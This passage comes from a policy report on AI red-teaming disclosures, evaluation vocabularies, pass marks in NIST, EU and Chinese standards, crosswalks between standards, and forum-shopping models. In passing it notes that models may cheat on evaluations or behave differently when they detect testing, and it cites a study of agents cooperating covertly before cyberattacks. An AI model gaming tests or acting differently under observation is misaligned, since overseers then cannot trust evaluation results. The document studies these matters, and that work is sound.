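- the version of the model or product, and which safeguards were on
- the failures that testers looked for, and the important ones they did not
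- who the testers were, who paid them and what instructions they got
- their access, time and computing resources
- what they found, what the developer changed and whether anyone tested the changes

The two developers from the introduction could each answer these questions in a few lines, and few customers would then confuse their tests, even if both were still called "red-teaming". The first might write: "We paid twelve outside chemists and security specialists to spend six weeks testing the finished product with its safeguards on. They checked whether it would help with chemical weapons and did not test for bias. They found nine failures, and we fixed seven before release." The second would have to write: "A script put 500 rude questions to an early version of our model overnight and counted the swear words in the replies. Nobody tried to get round the safeguards."

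FedRAMP's rule for cloud companies shows that a government can require a plan, a report and an outside check without prescribing each attack. STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, is a partial precedent in AI. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends that developers align their reports with STREAM so that readers can compare companies. The paper also recommends making reports proportional to the risk, so a small firm with a harmless product would not have to write hundreds of pages.

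Developers have a fair reason to keep some findings secret, since a working example could help attackers. This doesn't justify withholding everything. The exercise's length, cost and untested areas would rarely help anyone break into a product, although an overly specific list of untested areas could point attackers to weak spots. A developer could give the detailed list and the harmful examples to a regulator or an outside assessor and publish a summary.

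A reporting rule would still need a definition, because it has to say which tests it covers. If it covered only what developers called "red-teaming", a developer could avoid it by calling the same work "stress-testing". The rule would be harder to avoid if it applied whenever a developer relied on adversarial testing to support a claim or meet a duty, whatever the developer called the testing. The definition could then stay broad, since the report would show how much testing had taken place.

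## What counts as an evaluation, and who sets the pass mark?

A red-teaming report can show how hard the testers tried and what they found. Deciding whether the system did well enough to release requires a pass mark, which most AI standards don't set. Red-teaming is only one kind of test, and standards bodies use six overlapping terms for checking in general: testing, verification, validation, evaluation, conformity assessment and audit.

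### Six words for checking

NIST groups test, evaluation, verification and validation together as "TEVV". Its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline for a future international standard, makes evaluation the broadest of the four. Evaluating a system means using a documented method to determine whether, or how far, it meets a set of criteria. Verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals, and testing is one of many ways to evaluate a system.

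ISO/IEC 17000 (2020), the vocabulary that certification bodies use, defines conformity assessment and audit. The table applies all six terms to a hypothetical chatbot that a hospital buys to answer patients' questions about medicines.

| Word | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Determining a characteristic by following a set procedure | Ask the chatbot 500 questions about doses and count the correct answers |
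| Verification | Checking that a product meets its specification | Check that it replies within three seconds, as the contract requires |
| Validation | Checking that a product suits its intended use | Find out whether this hospital's patients take the right dose after using it |
| Evaluation | Determining whether or how far a product meets a set of criteria | Combine the test scores with interviews of patients and nurses |
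| Conformity assessment | Demonstrating that something fulfils specified requirements | Show that the chatbot meets a named standard |
| Audit | Gathering information and judging objectively how far something fulfils the requirements | Examine the supplier's records to see whether it ran the tests that the standard requires |

A product can pass verification and fail validation. If the hospital's specification never mentioned children, the supplier could show that the chatbot met it, even though the chatbot gave parents adult doses for their children. Validation requires knowing the customer and the setting, so a developer that sells one model to thousands of customers can't do all of it for them.

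An audit or a conformity assessment does not have to involve an outsider. ISO/IEC 17000 allows the supplier, the customer or an independent body to assess conformity, and the EU's AI Act lets the makers of most hiring software assess their own products. Auditors may also work only from records and interviews, without running the system, so a law that requires an audit has to specify what the auditor must examine.

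Even within ISO, "verification" and "validation" have more than one meaning. NIST takes its definitions from ISO 9000, the vocabulary of quality management. ISO/IEC 17000 applies the terms to claims, where verification confirms that a claim is truthful and validation confirms that a claim about future use is plausible. Under ISO/IEC 17000, a certifier who "validated" the supplier's forecast that the chatbot would halve dosing errors would confirm only that the forecast was plausible.

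Definitions of "testing" also vary. NIST's outline restricts the term to a "strictly specified", repeatable procedure. The ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series on software testing also includes unscripted tests, in which testers decide what to try as they go. Improvised red-teaming therefore counts as testing under 29119, but probably not under NIST's outline. ISO/IEC's *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025), the final draft of TS 42119-2, explains how to apply the 29119 series to AI and adds specialist tests for data quality and for AI models.

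The international network of AI institutes, now known as NAAIMES, defines evaluation much more narrowly than NIST does. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines an evaluation as "a set of tasks presented to a model", which excludes interviews with people. According to a footnote, others call such a set a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the whole activity. A developer that reports 40 evaluations might therefore mean 40 sets of tasks or 40 investigations.

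NIST hasn't settled its own definitions. At the end of July 2026, it had only an outline of the TEVV standard, although it had released a full draft of a companion text on documentation. A week later, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft method for building customised assessments, asked the public how to define the same four terms. NIST plans to submit the finished TEVV draft to the US committee that deals with SC 42. If SC 42 adopts the project, NIST will have no more say over the result than a typical contributor.

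### Measuring without a pass mark

Much of the official guidance explains how to measure a model but leaves others to decide whether the result is good enough. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026. The draft offers voluntary practices for choosing and running benchmarks, and for analysing and reporting the results. NAAIMES built on that draft for outside evaluators, but excluded the interpretation of results from its scope. An evaluator could follow every recommendation, get a score of 62% and still not know whether that is good. NAAIMES does suggest comparing models with a baseline such as human performance, which would at least show whether 62% is unusual.

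The guidance is more useful for showing how the same model can get different scores. Suppose a model solves a hacking task in 10% of its attempts. If evaluators count the task as solved when any of ten independent attempts succeeds, the score is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Both figures are correct, but only the 65% would exceed a 50% limit. NAAIMES therefore asks evaluators to document how they combined the attempts. It also suggests using average scores to describe typical performance and worst-case scores to assess risk.

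Evaluators can also inflate a score by adjusting their prompts until the model does well on the questions used for the reported result. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in drawing out a model's abilities. As a starting point, it recommends adjusting prompts on 70–80% of the questions and holding back the rest until the final run. Models can also cheat, for instance by looking up answers online, and may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

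NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating AI-Driven Uplift* (2026) introduced CAISI's November draft on measuring uplift, the extra ability people gain from AI. Uplift studies compare people who have the AI with people who have only the usual resources, such as internet search. They are most relevant to safety when the task is a step towards doing harm.

Suppose 100 volunteers attempt a harmless laboratory task that resembles part of making a weapon, and a randomly chosen half of them can use a chatbot. If 30 people succeed with the chatbot and 20 succeed without it, the measured uplift is 20 percentage points, but with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 39 points. A larger study would narrow the interval, but no study of this kind could show how much uplift is too much, because that depends on how bad the harm would be and what other obstacles a criminal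 would face.

NIST's guidance sets no pass mark, which is reasonable because it is meant for everyone from chatbot developers to government buyers. But this means a developer can follow NIST's practices whatever score its model gets.

### A limit chosen by the developer

The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to evaluate their most capable models and decide whether the risks are acceptable. According to NAAIMES, the Code requires evaluations to have internal validity (the result reflects the model and not a fault in the test), external validity (the result carries over to real conditions) and reproducibility (other people can repeat the result).

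The Code lets the developer set the limit. For each systemic risk, the developer normally defines measurable tiers, based mainly on what the model can do, and must include at least one that the model hasn't reached. The developer must also explain how it judges whether the risk is acceptable, allow a safety margin and hold back the model if the risk is too high.

This commits developers to more than the NIST guidance does, but two developers can still reach opposite decisions from the same evidence. If one company sets its limit at 10 points of uplift and another at 30, the chatbot in the invented study, which showed 20 points, is unacceptable to the first and acceptable to the second. The safety margin also matters, because the true uplift could be as high as 39 points, above both limits.

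There is a good argument for letting companies choose their own limits. Nobody has established how much uplift in virology, for example, a society can tolerate, and a number written into the Code in 2025 might already look arbitrary. But the company choosing the limit also earns money from the release. The EU's AI Office sees the company's framework and can challenge it, but the public may see only a summary.

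### China's numbers

China's standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654, sets pass marks. SAMR and SAC require at least 90% of a model's sampled outputs to contain none of the 31 listed risks, which range from subversion to unhelpful medical answers. An appendix describes how to check this and gives more numbers.

| What assessors check | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
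| Generated content | 2,000 questions | 1,000 graded by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% free of the listed risks in both |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |
| Filtered training data | None | 4,000 items of each type by people, and 10% of the data by software | At least 96% clean by people's count and 98% by software's |

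The 90% figure is in the main text (clause 5.2), so anyone who claims to follow the standard has to meet it. The sizes of the question banks and samples, and the two refusal rates, are in Appendix B, which is for reference only. The 2024 document that preceded the standard, translated by CSET, had the requirements for the question banks in its main text.

The wording would therefore allow a provider to use a smaller sample, though a note in clause 5.2 refers readers to the appendix for the test method. A small sample gives an imprecise score. If a model passed nine questions out of ten, it would score 90%, but its true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

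### How much a 90% pass mark allows

In a sample of 1,000, a 90% pass mark allows 100 failures. If a model fails exactly 100 questions, the standard error of its pass rate is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0095.

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way, or 1.9 percentage points here, so the model's pass rate on similar questions is likely to be between about 88% and 92%. For the refusal test, 285 correct refusals out of 300 give a wider range, from about 92% to 97%.

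Models close to the pass mark can get the wrong verdict by chance. A model with a true pass rate of 89% has about a 17% chance of passing, and one with a true rate of 91% has about a 12% chance of failing. If the provider of the 89% model could draw three fresh samples and submit the best result, its chance of passing would rise to about 43%. A committee that wanted to be 95% confident that the true rate was at least 90% could allow only about 84 failures instead of 100.

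These figures treat the 1,000 questions as a random sample from a much larger pool. If assessors only want to know how the model would do on the provider's own bank of 2,000 questions, the margin shrinks to about 1.3 points, because they have already tried half of the bank. That smaller margin doesn't apply to the questions customers will ask that aren't in the bank.

NIST's statistical report AI 800-3 makes a similar distinction between accuracy on a benchmark and "generalized accuracy". The report analyzes the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks, using statistical models that account for differences in difficulty between questions. NIST says that in many cases these statistical models measure uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do. In a list of open questions about evaluation, NIST also observed that some published benchmark results don't mention uncertainty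 at all.

A model with a 90% pass rate could give dangerous answers far less than 10% of the time in everyday use. The test questions are written to bring out the listed risks, and most users ask about other things.

### What a number buys and what it costs

A numerical pass mark is useful mainly because other people can check whether a provider has met it. If a provider reports 130 failures in 1,000 answers, an official doesn't need to debate whether the company's attitude to risk is reasonable. The provider also can't quietly relax the standard after a bad result, as it could if it had chosen the limit itself. The pass mark is much less useful for comparing services, because providers can write different questions, and a service that scores 95% on easy questions may be worse than one that scores 91% on hard questions.

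Outsiders can check a result only if they know the criteria. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the White House announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of frontier AI in August 2026 but decided not to publish it. The criteria don't need to be secret, though the test questions may, since developers could train their models on them. In a paper summarised by UK AISI, the Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends that evaluators state their purpose and methods clearly and withhold only sensitive details such as weapons datasets.

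A fixed test also encourages developers to train their models for that particular test. GB/T 45654 partly encourages this. Clause 5.1 suggests that providers build a bank of risky questions, use it to improve the model and then test the model again. The appendix explains how to build the question bank for the assessment, but doesn't tell providers to keep those questions separate from the ones used to improve the model, a separation NAAIMES treats as essential.

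Suppose a model fails 300 of 2,000 questions, a pass rate of 85%. The provider trains it on those 300 until it answers 200 of them acceptably. The pass rate on the question bank is now 95%, but on new questions it might have risen only to 86%. The appendix calls for updating the bank at least monthly, which helps if assessors use the new questions before the provider trains on them.

NIST has tried a stronger remedy, the AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models on data that their developers haven't seen (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, July 2026). Developers therefore have to trust that NIST's hidden questions are fair. The program will begin with models that process both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

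A single pass rate works worst for failures that are rare but severe. Under GB/T 45654, a bank of 2,000 questions needs only 20 on endangering people's health. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of them. A model could give a harmful answer to all ten, lose one percentage point and still pass easily. The refusal test might not catch the problem either, because it only has to cover the risks under "socialist core values" and discrimination. A provider could therefore meet the pass marks with a chatbot that gave users poison recipes, as in case (c), unless the questions covered such recipes under another heading, such as terrorism.

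A perfect score wouldn't rule out rare failures. If a model answers 1,000 random questions without failing, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, a service that answered a million such questions a day would fail about 3,000 times a day. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in 10,000, assessors would need about 30,000 questions in a row without a failure. Software could grade that many answers cheaply, but people would still have to check that it recognised the severe failures.

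A committee could reduce the problem by setting separate limits for the worst outcomes, so that good answers about copyright couldn't offset bad ones about poison. It would then have to decide which outcomes were worst. The Chinese standard's single pass rate counts every failure equally, so it doesn't require that decision.

### ISO/IEC's planned standard for text generators

ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 is meant to make tests of text-generating AI more consistent. According to ISO/IEC's proposal, *Quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems that utilize generative AI*, methods are fragmented and developers have been asking for standard ones. The specification will treat safety as part of quality and cover how to document results and how to interpret them, which NAAIMES left out.

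The proposed standard would explain how benchmarking, which uses a target or criteria fixed in advance, complements red-teaming, in which testers can change their approach as they learn how the system responds. The proposal limits red-teaming to attacks made through prompts and excludes methods such as corrupting the training data. A developer could therefore follow the finished standard without checking for many of the attacks in NIST's taxonomy.

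The proposal also rules out "specific quantitative technical details", such as a minimum number of prompts. An auditor could check whether a developer had covered the required concerns and documented the results, but could not use the standard to decide whether 50 prompts were enough. The standard could therefore apply to both a recipe assistant and a medical chatbot, which need different amounts of testing. Anyone who wants a minimum sample or a pass mark for a particular product will have to write it into a contract, a law or a more specialised standard.

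## What do crosswalks between standards settle?

A crosswalk is a table that matches the parts of one document with the parts of another. If a customer asks a supplier with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for NIST's AI Risk Management Framework instead, the supplier could look for a crosswalk rather than compare the two documents itself to work out what it still has to do. Crosswalks help people find their way around an unfamiliar document, but they rarely show whether a company that meets one document has met the other, and most don't compare definitions.

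### Who writes the tables

NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page lists the tables that match other documents to the framework. INCITS, the US standards organisation whose AI committee deals with SC 42, provided several of them.

| Matched with NIST's framework | Provider | Date |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, AI management | Microsoft | Not given |
| ISO/IEC 23894, risk management | INCITS | Revised August 2025 |
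| ISO/IEC 42005, impact assessment | INCITS | August 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 5338 and 5339, life cycle and applications | INCITS | April 2024 |
| AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework | NIST, then Singapore's IMDA for generative AI | October 2023 and May 2025 |
| Japan's AI Guidelines for Business | Japan's AI Safety Institute | April and September 2024 |

None of these tables is binding. NIST warns that listing a crosswalk doesn't imply that it endorses the other document, or that either document covers everything in the other. Its staff check that a submission reflects NIST's own framework accurately and isn't an advertisement, but NIST doesn't promise to check how the submission represents the other document. NIST also requires the other document to be free online. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't seem to meet that condition because ISO sells it, so many readers can't check the ISO side of a crosswalk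 either.

The Singaporean and Japanese tables come closest to being official, because government bodies wrote them. Japan AISI (2025) counts both Japanese tables among its deliverables.

### Safety and security in the ISO/IEC 42001 table

NIST's framework divides its four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage) into numbered outcomes. Under Measure 2.6, which concerns safety, an organisation should regularly evaluate its AI system for safety risks and demonstrate that the system is safe, that the remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance, and that the system can "fail safely", particularly when operating beyond the limits of its knowledge.

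In the crosswalk on NIST's site, Microsoft matches this outcome with four headings from ISO/IEC 42001:

- AI risk assessment (8.2)
- AI system verification and validation (B.6.2.4)
- AI system operation and monitoring (B.6.2.6)
- AI system recording of event logs (B.6.2.8)

Suppose a supplier assesses the risks of a hospital's medicines chatbot every year, tests the chatbot against its specification, monitors it and keeps logs. An auditor could be satisfied on all four points. But if nobody has asked the chatbot about a drug released after its training, the supplier doesn't know whether it would refer the patient to a pharmacist or invent a dose. The supplier hasn't shown that the chatbot fails safely, so it hasn't achieved Measure 2.6.

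Achieving Measure 2.6 would not be enough to earn the supplier an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The standard also requires internal audits and management reviews, which a start-up could lack even if it had tested its product thoroughly.

The match on security is looser. Under Measure 2.7, an organisation evaluates and documents the system's security and resilience. Microsoft matches this measure to seven headings, including roles and responsibilities, data for development, documentation of the design, and objectives for responsible use. None mentions security, and the clause on verification and validation isn't included. A company could have all the paperwork these headings suggest without anyone having tried to steal the model's weights or jailbreak it.

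That clause on verification and validation appears in at least nine other rows. It is the only match for Measure 2.2, which concerns protecting people who take part in evaluations. Verifying that a chatbot meets its specification doesn't show that the volunteers who tested it consented.

The table also contains mistakes. It gives B.2.2 the title "AI policy" in some rows and "Customers" in another. And it refers to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, so a careful user should check each entry against the published standard.

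### Matching processes, and occasionally words

The other ISO/IEC tables also match processes. In the ISO/IEC 23894 crosswalk on NIST's site, INCITS sorts the standard's clauses under the four functions of NIST's framework, with no row for safety or security. The crosswalk doesn't compare definitions of risk, even though ISO/IEC 23894 builds on ISO 31000, whose definition of risk made the international texts unsuitable for the EU's AI Act. INCITS finds no match for the clause on communication and consultation, which is debatable because the framework has a category on engaging with "relevant AI actors".

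A crosswalk can be most informative where its cells are blank. NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology* leaves 8 of the AI Risk Management Framework's 19 categories empty, including all four under Manage. A company can see from these gaps that assessing an AI system's impact is only part of managing its risks.

In the table for ISO/IEC 5339 on NIST's site, "Secure and Resilient" has a matching clause but "Safe" has none. This blank is less helpful because the table doesn't indicate whether the standard omits safety or covers it under another heading.

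NIST's *Crosswalk 1*, on Japan's guidelines, is an exception because it puts definitions side by side. NIST's definition of safety applies to systems, which should not endanger life, health, property or the environment "under defined conditions". Japan's applies to companies, which "should not harm the lives, bodies, and property of stakeholders". Both NIST and Japan define security by confidentiality, integrity and availability, but Japan's guidelines require only reasonable measures given current technology. Japan's guidelines treat robustness as part of safety, while NIST treats it as part of being valid and reliable. Japan's guidelines do not clearly mention resilience.

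Five months later, NIST's *Crosswalk 2* compared the same two documents by topic. It lists "No differences noted" for 33 of its 39 topics, including "Safety" and "Secure and Resilient". A footnote explains that this means no major conceptual differences, and that smaller ones may exist. This is still hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that Japan's guidelines don't clearly mention resilience. The security row also cites section 8 of Japan's principles, although security is number 5 in the earlier table.

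### Stating how two items are related

NIST already has a better method for mapping standards, described in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (IR 8477). Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) observe there that many existing mappings link two items without explaining the link. Readers can't tell whether the items are equivalent, whether they overlap or whether one is a step towards the other, so they have to guess or read both documents.

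The report asks authors to write down who will use the mapping and why, choose a style of relationship, and then judge each pair. One style comes from set theory and offers five relations between items A and B:

- **Equal:** A and B are the same, though not necessarily in identical words.
- **Subset of:** B contains everything in A and more.
- **Superset of:** A contains everything in B and more.
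- **Intersects with:** A and B overlap, but each has something that the other lacks.
- **No relationship:** A and B don't overlap.

A crosswalk's author must also state whether the comparison is syntactic (based on wording), semantic (based on meaning) or functional (based on the results of carrying the items out). This choice can change the result. Scarfone and colleagues compare two nearly identical sentences about managing identities, one with "users" where the other has "individuals". The sentences intersect in wording, but they are equal in meaning if both documents use the two words for the same people.

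The method can be applied to two pairs of definitions of robustness and safety:

| Pair (A compared with B) | Wording | Meaning | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness: ISO/IEC 22989 ("any circumstances") with ISO/IEC TS 5723 ("a variety of circumstances") | Intersects | Superset | Equal, if testers choose the same conditions |
| Safety: NIST's framework with Japan's guidelines | Intersects | Intersects | Intersects |

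ISO/IEC 22989 defines robustness in terms of "any circumstances", which covers more than "a variety of circumstances", so a crosswalk based on the circumstances covered would label its definition a "superset". Fewer systems can satisfy that definition, however, so a crosswalk based on the systems that qualify would label it a "subset". Whoever writes the crosswalk needs to state which comparison the label refers to. Nobody can test every circumstance, so two laboratories that start from different definitions might still run exactly the same tests.

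"Intersects with" is a more accurate verdict on NIST's and Japan's safety definitions than "No differences noted", because each definition covers a case that the other misses. Suppose a driverless car hits a pedestrian in fog, and its maker had excluded fog from the defined conditions. Japan's definition covers this harm, assuming that a pedestrian counts as a stakeholder, but NIST's doesn't. Now suppose the car stops a few centimetres from her on a clear day. It has endangered her life, which NIST's definition covers, but it hasn't harmed her, so Japan's definition doesn't apply.

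The method still requires judgement, and Scarfone and colleagues recommend having other experts review a sample of any mapping. They wrote it for NIST's publications on cybersecurity and privacy, though they expect it to work for other subjects. INCITS wasn't required to use it for AI, and the two tables it provided 18 months later have no labels for the relations.

### Attempts to agree on the words

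The alternative to mapping different definitions is to agree on common ones. The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council (2022), a forum for officials from both sides, set out to develop "a shared understanding of basic terms" for AI. It published the first edition of its *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* in May 2023. For many of its 65 terms, the document gives an EU definition, a US definition and an agreed one.

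The EU's entry for safety came from AI researchers and concerned accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from mistakes in designing or training a system. The US entry was the ISO/IEC TS 5723 definition, which NIST also uses. The experts adopted the US entry unchanged, although the two differ in what they cover. If a badly chosen training goal makes a hiring program reject women, that is an accident under the EU entry but not a safety problem under the US one, because it doesn't endanger life, health, property or the environment.

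The experts adopted the US entry for security as well, because there was no EU one. They combined the EU and US entries for robustness and added a "social perspective" meant to ensure that "no unintentional harm can occur". Their definition of robustness therefore covers much of what other documents call safety. They kept the older sense of "red-team", a group that imitates an attack on an organisation. Five months later, President Biden's executive order gave AI red-teaming a far wider meaning.

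The list left out 41 "pending" terms, including harm, risk, misuse and incident, which the experts set aside mostly to avoid interfering with legislation. So they agreed that robustness should prevent unintentional harm without agreeing on what harm was. They also said they weren't aiming for complete harmonisation, since the two legal systems might need different definitions.

In April 2024, the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council published a second edition of its list of AI terms, adding 13 terms and amending 24 after receiving 34 contributions from outside experts. The added and amended terms don't include safety, security, robustness or red-team. Nobody had commented on 24 of the original 65 terms, which the drafters took as evidence of "an emerging consensus". This is weak evidence, because people may also not comment on definitions they don't expect to use.

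The work seems to have stopped with the second edition, which came out for the council's sixth meeting, in Leuven. Digital Policy Alert's timeline of the council's work on AI ends with that meeting, and USTR's *U.S-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024) is now on an archived page of the US trade representative's website. Neither fact proves that the project is over, but the EU has since defined two of the pending terms, risk and reasonably foreseeable misuse, in the AI Act without the US.

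NIST's 2023 glossary of trustworthy AI is less ambitious. It collects definitions from published sources and often gives several for the same term. A reader can use it to see that a word is ambiguous, but if a contract relied on such a glossary to define "safety", the parties would still have to settle which definition they meant.

SC 42 has been revising ISO/IEC 22989, the vocabulary that many of its other standards rely on. A revision could remove some conflicts in the vocabulary itself. For example, if the committee replaced "any circumstances" with "specified circumstances", the definition of robustness would become testable. But a revision would also make existing comparisons out of date, including the table above. A crosswalk therefore needs to give the edition of each document, as the INCITS table for ISO/IEC 5338 and 5339 does.

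Since late 2025, ISO and IEC have also worked more closely on AI standards with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. This could stop the three from starting rival projects, but the definitions they have already published stay in place until the responsible committees revise them.

### How much do experts want a common vocabulary?

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked experts which projects would do most for AI security. A standard taxonomy, an agreed set of terms and the relations between them, came ninth in the published list of the most cost-effective projects but didn't make the top ten for importance.

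The researchers started with five interviews, which produced a list of about 60 projects. At a workshop, 14 experts from industry, government and civil society extended the list and scored each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated the effort each project would take, and two researchers counted the existing efforts on it. The researchers then calculated:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

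The last term divides the credit among everyone already working on a problem. If one group is already writing a glossary, for example, the score for starting another is half what it would be if there were none.

The researchers converted the importance scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them, so a single 5 counts as much as ten 4s. The taxonomy averaged 15.2, against 46.9 for the top project, a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI. But the taxonomy scored 0.51 for cost-effectiveness and the deterrence strategy only 0.18, because deterrence would take far more effort or already has more people working on it.

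The taxonomy's ninth place depended on one expert's score. Only one set of scores fits the published average and spread: one 5, five 4s, two 3s and two 2s, which gives (100 + 50 + 2 + 0) ÷ 10 = 15.2. If the expert who gave the 5 had given a 4, the average would have been 6.2 and the cost-effectiveness about 0.21, too low for the top ten. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that small panels and the stretched scale make the results sensitive to individual judgements. The study is better evidence that most of these experts thought a taxonomy fairly important than that it belongs in ninth place.

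Some of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and security assessments, and they disclose that the company could profit from several of the recommendations. This potential conflict of interest matters less for a taxonomy than for a recommendation like the proposed red-teaming specifications, which ranked second for cost-effectiveness.

Their advice on terminology is more useful than the ranking. They suggest a glossary that records competing definitions and where people use them, surveys of how different groups use the main terms, and tests of whether new definitions improve understanding. They also warn against standardising too early, because some disputes over words are disputes about substance. Whether "safety" should include discrimination is one of these. A committee could choose a definition, but people would still disagree about what developers owe the public.

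### Less work, or false equality?

The main argument for crosswalks is that they save money. A supplier that keeps test reports and event logs for its ISO/IEC 42001 auditor can use a crosswalk to see where those records might also help with NIST's framework. Small companies gain most, since they are least able to pay someone to read every standard. The EU and US experts also expected more closely aligned terminology to reduce compliance costs.

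One objection to crosswalks is that a table makes unequal duties look equal. Microsoft's table puts "demonstrated to be safe" opposite "recording of event logs" without showing that the first requires much more than the second. A hospital's purchasing officer who hasn't bought a copy of ISO/IEC 42001 could easily conclude that a supplier certified to it has demonstrated safety.

A crosswalk saves work when a supplier uses it as an index and still checks whether its records are good enough. A matched row doesn't prove that they are. NIST puts its disclaimers on the page that lists the crosswalks, so a customer who receives only the table may never see them.

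Crosswalk authors could keep most of the saving and prevent much of the confusion by labelling how the items relate. In one IR 8477 style, an item that "supports" another is labelled either "integral to" it (necessary) or an "example of" how to achieve it (optional). The row for Measure 2.6 might then label risk assessment, verification and validation, and monitoring as "integral to" the measure, and event logs as an "example of" how to achieve it. It might also note that these headings don't cover failing safely beyond the system's knowledge limits.

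Labelling every row this way would take a long time, and Scarfone and colleagues advise against including more detail than readers need. But a customer buying a medical chatbot may need labels only for the safety and security rows, which the supplier could write in an afternoon.

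## Can developers choose the reading that suits them?

A developer that writes "we red-team our models for safety" could run the cheapest tests that fit those words and still get credit for expensive ones. For this to work, four conditions have to hold together:

- the promise or law names no document that defines its words
- the available definitions demand different amounts of work
- outsiders can't see which definition the developer used
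- nobody with authority decides which definition applies

The developer gains less from choosing its own definition when any of these conditions is missing. It has little to choose if its promise names a precise document, and the choice doesn't matter if both definitions lead to the same tests. Customers who can see that the developer picked the easier definition can trust the claim less or buy elsewhere. A regulator with the power to insist on the harder one can make the developer do the missing work. Developers are rarely completely free of outside authority, because a court can interpret almost any promise that someone sues over, but the ruling may come years after the release.

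Even where all four hold, they show only that a developer had the opportunity to choose a convenient definition. Two companies may use "safety" differently because one hired its staff from carmakers and the other from chatbot research. To prove a deliberate choice, one would have to show that a company knew of a stricter definition and avoided it to save work or hide a result. An internal message or a change of wording straight after a failed test might show this.

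### What economists expect

Lawyers speak of forum shopping when someone picks the court most likely to rule in their favour. Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, applied the idea to companies choosing among standards bodies and other certifiers. In their model, a company (the "sponsor") wants people to adopt its technology and needs somebody credible to endorse it. The game has three stages:

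1. The sponsor picks a standards body and decides what concessions to offer users, such as free use of its patents.
2. The body studies the technology, discovers its quality and decides whether to endorse it.
3. Users decide whether to adopt the technology.

Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, give a simple version of the mathematics. The benefit to users is

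*U* = *a* + *b* + *c*,

where *a* is the appeal that everyone already knows about, *b* is the quality that only the standards body discovers, and *c* is the value of the concessions. Users adopt an endorsed technology if they expect *U* to be at least zero. The body endorses it if

*U* + *απ*(*c*) ≥ 0.

Here *π*(*c*) is the sponsor's profit, which falls as the concessions grow, and *α* is the weight the body gives to that profit. A body with a high *α* is friendly to sponsors and will endorse some technologies that leave users worse off.

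Suppose *b* is equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and 10, and the sponsor earns 10 if it concedes nothing. For a fairly appealing technology, with *a* = −2, the sponsor can use a friendly body with *α* = 0.8. That body endorses the technology if *b* is at least −6, so the chance of endorsement is 80%. The average *b* given endorsement is 2, so users just break even and adopt the technology.

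The same friendly body couldn't help a much less appealing technology, with *a* = −8. It would endorse the technology whenever *b* was at least 0, so users would expect to lose 3 points and would ignore the endorsement. The sponsor needs a strict body with *α* = 0.2, which endorses the technology only if *b* is at least 6. The sponsor then has a 20% chance of endorsement and an expected profit of 2.

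A concession worth 2 points to users would help this sponsor. Users would then accept an endorsement from a body that required *b* to be at least 2, which would double the sponsor's chance from 20% to 40%. If the concession reduced its profit from 10 to 8, its expected profit would still rise from 2 to 3.2. The sponsor of the more appealing technology would gain nothing from the same concession. Its chance would rise from 80% to 100%, but its profit would fall from 10 to 8, so its expected profit would stay at 8.

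This illustrates Lerner and Tirole's main result: sponsors of weak technologies choose stricter bodies and concede more, while sponsors of attractive ones can choose friendly bodies and concede little. In the model, this happens because users know how strict each body is.

Chiao and colleagues checked some of the predictions against data on nearly 60 standards bodies, most of them in information technology, telecommunications and electronics. As predicted, bodies that were friendlier to sponsors demanded fewer concessions, and the link was stronger in fields with many competing bodies. Where there are few, as in AI, the theory allows the opposite pattern, because a friendly body may have to demand large concessions to convince users. The sample wasn't random and left out bodies that had already failed. The concessions concerned patent licences, so the study is only indirect evidence about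 safety.

### Where the model stops fitting AI

The comforting result holds only if users know which body the sponsor chose. Suppose the sponsor of the unappealing technology secretly uses the friendly body while users assume it used the strict one. They adopt the technology because they expect to break even, but they lose 3 points on average. The sponsor's chance of an endorsement rises from 20% to 50%, so it has a strong reason to hide its choice. Customers are in much the same position when they read "we red-team our models" without knowing what the developer means by it.

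A developer also doesn't need approval from NIST, ISO/IEC or anyone else to use these words. It picks a definition, judges its own work and announces the result, so the second stage of the game is missing. The game is a better model when a developer hires an outside auditor or seeks certification to ISO/IEC 42001.

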